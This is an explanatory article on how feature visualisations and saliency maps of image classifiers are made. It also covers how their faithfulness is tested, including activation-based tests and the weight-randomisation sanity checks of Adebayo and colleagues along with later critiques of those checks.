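# Faithfulness of feature visualisations of neural networks, and what regularisation does to it

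## What is a feature visualisation, and how does it differ from a saliency map?

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that strongly activates one chosen part of a neural network. It is usually made by starting from random noise and gradually adjusting the pixels until that part responds strongly. Researchers use the image to explain what the part responds to in general, so if the image is full of fur, a viewer would naturally conclude that the part detects fur. A saliency map instead explains the network's output for one existing photograph, by marking the pixels that mattered most to that output. Both methods come from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and in their simplest forms both use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's response.

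### Units, activations and gradients

GoogLeNet is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs one score for each class. Layers are made up of neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the class scores are correct for most of the training photographs. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

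A unit is whatever part of the network one wants to explain. It may be a single neuron, one of the class scores at the end, or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. It may also be a channel, which is the grid of activations a layer produces by applying one small filter at every position of the image. The channel's activation is then, for example, the average over the grid.

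Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing a longer article of the same name, describes units in GoogLeNet as detecting edges in the early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects in later ones. This is now the standard account, and it rests largely on feature visualisations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) says more generally that many common intuitions about the insides of networks come from these images, so those intuitions depend on the images being accurate.

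The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image has one entry for every number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. Researchers use the same algorithm in training to work out how to change the weights, but to explain a network they keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead.

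### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and gave it the name activation maximisation. They reasoned that the pattern to which a unit responds most strongly could serve as a first approximation to what the unit does. In a general form that covers most later work, the method looks for

x∗ = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

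Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and "argmax" means the image for which the bracketed expression is largest. R(x) is a regulariser, a number that is high for images the researcher does not want, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, only the activation matters. Some regularisers filter or shift the image during the search instead of adding a penalty, so the formula describes them only loosely. Erhan and colleagues used no penalty term, but held the image's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) at the average for the training data. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a class score as a(x) and the sum of squared pixel values as R(x). They were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to convolutional ImageNet classifiers.

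Nobody can try every possible image, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent:

1. Choose the unit, freeze the network's weights and fill an image with random numbers.
2. Pass the image through the network and record the unit's activation, which at this stage is usually low.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation (less the penalty, if there is one) with respect to every pixel value.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image. Values with a positive entry go up, values with a negative entry go down, and those with large entries move furthest.
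5. Return to step 2 with the new image.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the update x ← x + η ∂a/∂x for the fourth step, where η is the step size, and repeat it 1,000 times. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation no longer increased by much. The starting image can also vary. Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) shows three stages of a search for a unit associated with golf balls. The image begins as noise, then circular shapes emerge, and by the end it clearly looks like a golf ball.

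For example, before the cut-off at zero, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x, ignoring a constant. Its gradient is the list of weights, w, for every image. If λ = 0 and nothing bounds the pixel values, the activation can grow without limit, because doubling the image doubles the sum. If λ > 0 and R(x) is the sum of squared pixel values, a(x) − λR(x) is largest at x = w/(2λ). The feature visualisation is then a scaled copy of the neuron's weights, which is about as exact as an explanation of the neuron can be.

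Deeper units have no such solution. Their activation, as a function of the image, can have many separate peaks, and the one gradient ascent reaches depends on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit. They were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 × 12). With 20 × 20 patches, the agreement broke down. ImageNet classifiers take in far larger images, so a unit in such a network may not have a single best image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies.

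When the unit is a class, one must also choose whether to maximise its raw score or its probability. The classifier converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of "dog" can rise because the evidence for every other class has fallen. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score, and found that maximising the probability gave poor images. Olah and colleagues also got better images from the raw score but were less sure why; the probability may be harder to optimise.

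### Why the plain search gives noise

On a modern image classifier, the search with λ = 0 tends to increase the activation but fill the image with what Olah and colleagues call high-frequency patterns, where the values change sharply from one pixel to the next. A person sees little in the image beyond static.

Part of the explanation is that the objective rewards only activation, not resemblance to photographs. Recognisable pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and nothing keeps the search among them. The gradient also pushes the search away from them. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient often has large high-frequency components, while natural images consist mostly of coarse structure. Olah and colleagues trace some of this to the operations that shrink the grid of activations between layers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient during the backward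 pass, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. They also connect it with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. These alterations can also be found by gradient ascent.

The noisy image is a correct solution to the formula, because the network does respond to it, often more strongly than to any photograph. But researchers usually want to know what the unit picks out in the images that the network ordinarily processes, and the noisy image is poor evidence of that.

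Regularisers are the usual remedy. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because, according to its abstract, earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable images. In 2017 Olah and colleagues observed that most notable papers on the subject had an approach to regularisation as one of their main points. They wrote that weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but gives images with less connection to real use, whereas strong regularisation gives realistic images in which it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the regulariser.

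### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues brought activation maximisation to ImageNet classifiers, and the same paper describes the simplest kind of saliency map. This map is computed from a photograph and a class, such as a picture of a dog and the class "dog". One passes the photograph through the network, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel value, and discards the signs. Each pixel then has three magnitudes, one per colour, and the largest is its saliency. The map, displayed as a grey-scale image, is bright where a small change to the photograph would change the score most.

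A gradient saliency map relies on the class score behaving roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels near the chosen photograph, with the gradient supplying the weights. Further away, this approximation can fail. The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from image labels. Later saliency methods replace the raw gradient with more elaborate scores, but they still take one input and one output and assign a number to each pixel or region.

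### Local and global explanation

Both methods differentiate a unit's activation with respect to pixels. A saliency map computes the gradient once, at a real photograph, and displays it. Activation maximisation follows the gradient for hundreds or thousands of steps and displays the resulting image. For a purely linear classifier, the two would look nearly the same because the gradient is the same list of weights at every image. Every photograph would have the same saliency map, and the feature visualisation would show those same weights with their signs. In real networks, the two differ because the gradient changes from one image to the next.

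A saliency map is thus a local explanation, which accounts for the output on one input. If the map for one dog photograph lights up the muzzle, that leaves open whether the classifier relies on muzzles in other photographs, or on grass. A feature visualisation is a global explanation. Simonyan and colleagues wrote of their class images that they depict the network's notion of a class and are "not specific to any particular image", and Geirhos and colleagues describe the target as the general sensitivity of a unit. (Terminology has drifted here. Olah and colleagues note that some older papers use "feature visualization" for what most people now call attribution or saliency maps.)

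A feature visualisation is meant to describe what a unit responds to in general, which is more ambitious and harder to check than a saliency map's explanation of a single classification. Researchers can test a saliency map by altering the marked pixels and running the classifier again. A feature visualisation has no original photograph to alter, and it shows only one extreme of the unit's activation, so readers have to infer what the unit does at ordinary levels.

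An older way to get a global explanation is to search a dataset for the images that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many images to keep and which part of each image is responsible. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that running every image through the network takes computation and that the dataset may lack the informative images. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs, but they use both methods together. For one GoogLeNet neuron, a single visualisation suggested the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set suggested fur texture instead, and the dataset images were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

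### Present uses

Much recent work applies activation maximisation to directions instead of neurons, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as the cat-and-car neuron does. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of numbers, most of them close to zero for any given input. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the layer, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Flovik's golf-ball unit is one such entry. It comes from ResNet-18, an image classifier, after further training on ten ImageNet classes. Flovik pairs the synthesised image with saliency-type maps that show where the same feature is active in single photographs, and then edits the classifier's weights. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to close to zero and barely changed accuracy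 on the other classes. This is good evidence that the feature matters to the classifier, but little evidence about the synthesised images, since the edit would have worked just as well if they had been unreadable.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Visualisations of the model's raw channels were mostly muddled, and one mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Features from a sparse autoencoder gave clearer results, including a human figure and a set of strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset images for the stroke feature shared that diagonal composition but had no object in common. Activation strength did not separate the readable images from the muddled ones. The muddled animal channel reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and the readable diagonal feature reached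 10.6, against an observed maximum of 3 to 4. In the calibration runs, the search collapsed into noise on every channel and feature unless it started from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the target feature artificially amplified.

The method is now used well beyond photographs of everyday objects. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a classifier of nerve cells grown from the cells of Parkinson's patients. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to a network that counts bacterial colonies. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for text prompts, rather than images, that activate features of a language model.

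Perhaps the most ambitious recent use of feature visualisation is in neuroscience. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) study a network that predicts brain-scan responses to video. They synthesised still images to maximise the predicted response of seven brain regions. For the fusiform face area, which responds preferentially to faces in people, all five runs produced eyes, noses or jaw lines. They take this as a sign that the network has recovered part of the brain's functional organisation, a stronger conclusion than accurate prediction alone would allow. They avoided regularisers that draw on a model of natural images, because a face might then come from the regulariser, and used only a mild frequency penalty and a coarse image grid. The results call for some caution, because in their main figure they replaced one of the five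 face-area images with the clearest face the procedure had ever produced. The best optimised image also drove the predicted response to about 0.34, roughly four times the 0.08 for a portrait photograph, which Bladon and Bent interpret as the mark of an adversarial super-stimulus rather than a typical face.

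## What would make a feature visualisation faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A feature visualisation can have either property without the other, so even one that looks like static can describe the network correctly. Researchers have no agreed way of measuring faithfulness. The literature on feature visualisations uses at least four different tests of it, and an image can pass some of them while failing others.

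### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a reason for each of the model's decisions. The reasons will sound good because the generator has learned to imitate good reasons, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. An accurate explanation can also be unconvincing if the model is odd. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate visualisation of "boat" would be mostly water, and a viewer might well reject it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) similarly point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a saliency map for a medical scan may correctly show that a classifier relies on a confounder, something that merely accompanies the disease, and still be of little use to a doctor.

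Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People cannot judge faithfulness, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. This matters for feature visualisation because, as Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *IntActEval*, papers have generally judged methods by eye. A recognisable golf ball in a visualisation may still be some evidence about the network if nothing else in the procedure could have supplied it. That argument depends on the procedure, and it would fail if the regulariser had learned from photographs.

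Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced a widely used saliency method, wrote that a more faithful visualisation is typically less interpretable. Their reasoning was that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read for a deep network. (Interpretability is not quite plausibility, since a simple explanation may be unconvincing, but any readable image must likewise leave most of the network out.)

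This argument concerns the extreme case, and their own results show that one method's maps can be both more readable and more faithful than another's. People correctly identified the object category behind a Guided Grad-CAM map in 61.23% of cases, against 44.44% for Guided Backpropagation, an older method. Selvaraju and colleagues used the drop in class score when patches of the photograph are masked as their reference for faithfulness. Guided Grad-CAM maps also agreed better with this reference, although both rank correlations were low (0.261 against 0.168). So a regulariser that makes images more readable doesn't necessarily make them less faithful.

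### The activation test

The simplest test ranks images by how strongly they activate the unit. Of two images x₁ and x₂ for the same unit, x₁ is more faithful if

a(x₁) > a(x₂)

Gathers and colleagues start from the general idea that a faithful explanation is highly accurate to the model. For a feature visualisation, they take this to mean that the image maximises the unit's activation. Their IntActEval score adds up the activation over the course of the search. The muddled animal image from Stable Diffusion would easily count as faithful by this definition, because it raised its channel's activation far above the normal range.

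The test requires no human judgement because it uses only the network's activations. But Gathers and colleagues count dataset photographs as less faithful than synthetic images because the photographs produce lower activations. Oddly, a photograph of a dog that excites a dog unit would then be a worse explanation of the unit than a field of static that excites it more. The test also doesn't show why an activation is high, so it cannot distinguish a pattern that the unit detects in photographs from an adversarial one.

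A faithful visualisation must activate the unit above its usual level, since an image that doesn't cannot show what drives the unit. It need not reach the highest attainable activation. No level of activation is enough to make a visualisation faithful, because a(x∗) measures the unit's response to one image and gives no information about its response to others.

### The model-change test

Let x∗(θ) be the visualisation of a unit in a network with weights θ, and let d measure the difference between two images. If a change from θ to θ′ alters what the unit does, then

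d(x∗(θ), x∗(θ′))

should be clearly larger than the difference between two runs on the same network from different random starts. For example, if one retrains a network so that its "dog" output responds to cats, the image for that output should stop showing dogs.

The best-known version is for saliency maps. Poolpol and colleagues recount that Adebayo and colleagues found saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters.

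Conversely, the explanation should stay the same when the behaviour does. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this requirement to what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make identical decisions. The assumption is not safe for feature visualisation, because two networks can agree on every photograph but compute their answers differently, and accurate pictures of their insides should then differ.

 

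Geirhos and colleagues use both requirements without quite separating them. They define a method as unreliable if one can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data, but their formula describes two units that have the same visualisation and behave differently.

An image can pass the model-change test without being faithful. A program that scrambled the weights into a coloured pattern would give a new image after every change but explain nothing. Passing is still necessary when the change is drastic, such as replacing all the trained weights with random ones, because an image that stays the same after this cannot depend on what the network learned. With milder changes, even a faithful image may fail the test. For example, if a unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, squaring that output changes its middling activations a good deal, but the image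 that maximises it stays the same.

### The processing test

Let h(x) be the list of activations in some layer before the unit when the network processes image x, and let sim measure the similarity of two such lists. An image passes if, on average,

sim(h(x∗), h(x)) ≈ sim(h(x′), h(x))

where x and x′ are different photographs to which the unit responds. For example, a visualisation of "cat" should excite the same intermediate units for paws and whiskers as photographs of cats do.

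Geirhos and colleagues proposed this test because feature visualisations are supposed to explain how networks process natural images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies a related standard to saliency maps, evaluating them by how far activations inside the network deviate as well as by the effect on the output.

An invented unit shows how an image can pass the activation test and fail this one. Suppose the unit outputs

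a(x) = f(x) + max(0, s(x) − 10)

where f responds to feathers and ranges from 0 to 5, and s responds to fine stripes. On photographs s stays below 10, so the second term is zero and the unit is purely a feather detector. But a synthetic image of stripes can drive s to 40, which gives an activation of at least 30, six times what feathers alone can produce. The image that maximises the activation therefore shows stripes, and it excites the unit through a part of the network that contributes nothing on photographs.

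Geirhos and colleagues built networks with a similar property. They also found that the first two-thirds of an ordinary Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) processed a class visualisation about as differently from photographs of that class as it processed photographs of unrelated classes.

Geirhos and colleagues describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness. It is clearly not sufficient, because a typical photograph of a cat would pass without showing which part of the photograph mattered. Whether it is necessary is more debatable, because optimisation can usefully leave out things that merely accompany the cause of a response. An image of whiskers with no cat or sofa behind them would lack many of the activations that real photographs share, so it would score lower on similarity for a good reason. Geirhos and colleagues allow for differences in low-level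 features but expect agreement in the middle and later layers.

### The prediction test

If a feature visualisation explains what a unit responds to in general, it should help someone predict the unit's activation on images they have not yet tried. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) gives the general form of this test, defining faithfulness as approximation performance for explanations that can simulate a model's output. Applied to a unit, the quantity to minimise is

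average over x in X of L(a(x), â(x))

where X is the set of inputs of interest, â(x) is the activation that someone predicts from the visualisation, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For example, a viewer who has seen an image of fur should predict a high activation for a spaniel and a low one for a bicycle.

Geirhos and colleagues use this test in their theoretical work, with three levels of difficulty: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it to within an error ε, and predicting only whether it is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. Forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, is a version with human participants, who see an input and an explanation and guess the model's decision without access to the model. This is compatible with the rule against human judgement because the score depends on what the model does, not on what people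 think of the explanation.

The result depends on the choice of X, since telling spaniels from bicycles is much easier than telling spaniels from wolves. It also depends on what the viewer already knows. Someone who knows that the unit is the class output for "dog" can predict well without the visualisation, so a fair experiment needs a comparison group that has not seen it.

Passing the prediction test also doesn't show that a visualisation explains how a unit works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system, although the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Passing the test is nearly sufficient for the more modest claim about what the unit responds to, provided that X is broad and the improvement comes from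 the image.

A failure by human viewers is harder to interpret. The visualisation of the linear neuron in the previous section is a scaled copy of its weights, so a computer could use it to rank every photograph correctly, but most people could not do the multiplication in their heads. An image has to work for human viewers if it is to inform them, but it can contain the right information even when they can't use it.

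### Why pixel deletion does not carry over

Researchers have many more tests for saliency maps. The deletion test, as Poolpol and colleagues describe it, ranks the patches of a photograph by their saliency, removes them one by one starting with the most important, and records the classifier's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so the confidence should rise quickly.

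Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give a more general measure. For a model f, an input x and a map Φ with one weight per pixel value, the infidelity is

E[ (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a random perturbation, I·Φ is the change predicted by the map Φ, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. For example, if f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 1), removing the first pixel means that I = (1, 0), and the output falls by 3. The map (3, 1) predicts this fall exactly, whereas the map (1, 3) predicts a fall of 1 and has a squared error of 4.

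Each of these tests needs an original input and a score for each of its pixels or patches, and a feature visualisation has neither. One could treat x∗ as the input and delete parts of it, but this would only show which parts of x∗ matter to the activation on x∗, which is again a local question. It would also be a poor way of telling good images from bad ones, because no small change can increase the activation at a peak, whether the image shows fur, stripes or static.

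The linear neuron is an exception, because using its weights as Φ gives an infidelity of zero at every input. Deeper units have no single list of weights that works for every input. Gathers and colleagues accordingly describe the existing metrics as built for local explanations. These metrics include ROAR, which removes important features and retrains the model.

Even for saliency maps, the tests are not fully settled, because their results can depend on how image patches are removed. Poolpol and colleagues compared maps for a breast-scan classifier. When they blacked out the patches, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random ranking (lower is better). When they instead excluded the patches from the network's attention computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. They suspect that the blacked-out images were so unlike the training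 data that the classifier's response to them was a poor test of the maps.

### Attempts at a general definition

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is a single but incompletely specified relation between explanation and model. To measure it, one must choose which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. They show that three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop in score when one keeps only the marked features, which should be small for a faithful explanation. Comprehensiveness is the drop when one deletes those features, which should be large.

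Suppose that either the face or the tail of a dog is enough for a classifier to give a score of 0.9. A map that marks only the face has perfect sufficiency, because the face alone keeps the score at 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because removing the face leaves the tail, which also keeps the score at 0.9. Both results are correct, because the face is sufficient for the classification but not necessary. Someone has to decide which of these facts the map was meant to convey.

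Shanklin and colleagues analyse only local explanations, but their diagnosis seems to fit feature visualisations too. The activation test compares images for one unit, the model-change test compares networks, the processing test compares activations inside one network, and the prediction test compares guesses with activations on new inputs. The appropriate test depends on the claim the image is used to support.

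Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, propose Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, a criterion that measures the alignment between explanation and model and brings existing perturbation-based evaluations into one framework. They argue that current practice ignores the geometry a model learns and the non-linear mappings involved, and they use differential geometry to correct for this. The criterion needs no threshold, and they apply it to feature visualisations, local linear approximations, sparse autoencoders and explanations written by language models. A common scale is useful for comparing such different methods, but researchers still need to say what an image is for, because alignment under perturbation is a different property from helping a person predict a unit's response to a new photograph.

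Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating explanations as either faithful or not, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will differ from it on some input. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, and whether that is enough for the intended use. For instance, a visualisation might predict a unit's response to photographs of animals quite well but be useless for photographs of cars.

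## Do saliency maps change when the model's weights change?

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers changes some saliency maps a lot and others hardly at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, while maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Their weight randomisation test, which later papers call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, is the best-known form of the model-change test. Its critics mostly accept that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned, but have shown that the test's scores are easy to misread.

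### How the test works

The test takes a trained network, a photograph and a saliency method. In its main form, cascading randomisation, one proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for the photograph and a chosen class.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same photograph and class.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
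5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until every layer is random.

Once all the layers are randomised, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks as it did before randomisation fails the test. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to find out which layers each map depends on. Researchers can apply the same procedure to synthesised images, since it isn't specific to saliency maps.

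A linear classifier shows what should happen: its gradient map is simply its list of weights, so randomising the weights replaces the whole map.

For step 4, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the n pixels of each map by their saliency, takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each pixel, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two maps put the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It also depends on whether the saliencies keep their signs. Suppose three pixels have saliencies of 3, −2 and 1, and randomising the weights changes these to −3, 2 and −1. Then ρ is −1 with the signs kept, but 1 if only the absolute values are compared, so the map seems not to have changed.

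The other common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two maps patch by patch and gives 1 for identical maps. Adebayo and colleagues used both measures and also compared the edge directions in the two maps. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs against random static, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero.

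### The results of 2018

For the ImageNet tests, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The main methods gave these results under cascading randomisation:

| Method | How it computes the map | What randomisation did to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score for each pixel value | Changed it |
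| Grad-CAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part | Changed it |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel value | Scrambled the signs but left the object's outline visible |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Scrambled the signs but left the object's outline visible |
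| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient, but sets negative entries to zero at each neuron's cut-off during the backward pass | Barely changed it |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | Barely changed it |

In one example, a network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced nearly indistinguishable maps of one X-ray before and after all the network's weights were randomised. Such a map would not help someone find out why the network had misjudged an age.

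Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Measured by structural similarity (SSIM), its maps for Inception v3 were among those that changed least, along with those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM maps are made up of broad, smooth regions, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted area moves somewhat.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had made the broader claim that random and trained weights generally give similar maps, based on 200 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. Even for plain gradients and integrated gradients, it reported that the rank correlation fell at first but then persisted through much of the randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes the test if the signs are kept.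 *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore gave correlations with and without signs. With signs, the correlation for integrated gradients on Inception v3 dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found the same for an Inception network in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). The finding of insensitivity to weights has therefore lasted for guided backpropagation and the methods built on it, but not for saliency maps in general.

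Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, so a viewer could easily mistake them for maps of a network that had learned to recognise digits.

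### Edges as the proposed reason

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image, using no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They suggested that some saliency methods in effect do image processing. The maps would then show the outlines of whatever is in the photograph, and a viewer who knows the correct class would read these outlines as the reason for the model's prediction.

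They worked through a small case to show how this can happen. Take a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter with weights w over a grey-scale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let a be 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1.

In a uniform part of the image, the values of a are the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some of the neighbouring values are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding area and the edge becomes visible in the saliency map. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones.

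Multiplying by the input is another reason some saliency maps preserve outlines. A handwritten digit on a background of zeros remains visible even when multiplied by random numbers. In their earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured more generally that local explanations mostly reflect the features computed in the lower layers, and that the network's architecture largely determines those features even before training. Their evidence includes a simple classifier built on the features of an untrained network, which can reach an error of only 2% on handwritten digits.

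This account is plausible for guided backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nie and colleagues that the method partly reconstructs its input. It doesn't explain why plain gradients pass the test, since they also trace edges in the one-filter network. Plain gradients may pass because they become so noisy in deeper networks that the noise hides any edges.

### Noise and the order of randomisation

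Noise is central to the criticism of the weight randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Binder, Weber and colleagues first point out that guided backpropagation does worse than plain gradients on this test but did much better on a version of the deletion test. For this version, they blurred the patches that each map rated highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Several variants of this method also beat gradients on the blurring test but not on the randomisation test.

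The first cause they identify is that random static scores almost perfectly on the randomisation test. For two patches A and B, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within each patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and printed new static each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. The check by Adebayo and colleagues bears this out, since two random maps had an average SSIM of 0.00023. Gradients in deep networks statistically resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise too.

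The second cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out in the maps before and after, while grass and the surface of a lake did not.

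Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose one neuron outputs 5 and another outputs 1, and both feed a neuron above through random weights drawn from the same normal distribution. If the stronger neuron's contribution is positive, the weaker one has only about a 6% chance of contributing more, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues. Many recent networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and contain no weights to randomise. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

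This argument is a strong reason not to read much into the first few steps of the cascade. It is weaker against the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every layer was random and no trained features were left to preserve. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test is also imperfect, because its results, like those of other deletion tests, depend on how one alters the patches.

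### Whether guided backpropagation really fails

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the original verdict. Yona and Greenfeld made images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared both with a random network. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for the random network. In a photograph with a single prominent object, a good explanation and an edge detector may mark much the same pixels, in which case the test is unlikely to tell them apart.

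Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomised one layer at a time in five networks and compared maps for 900 ImageNet photographs. All seven methods they tried passed, including guided backpropagation. They counted any average SSIM below 0.99 as a pass, which is very lenient, because on the perceived-similarity scale they used, scores between 0.95 and 0.99 still mean "good" similarity. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest sensitivity on three of the five networks.

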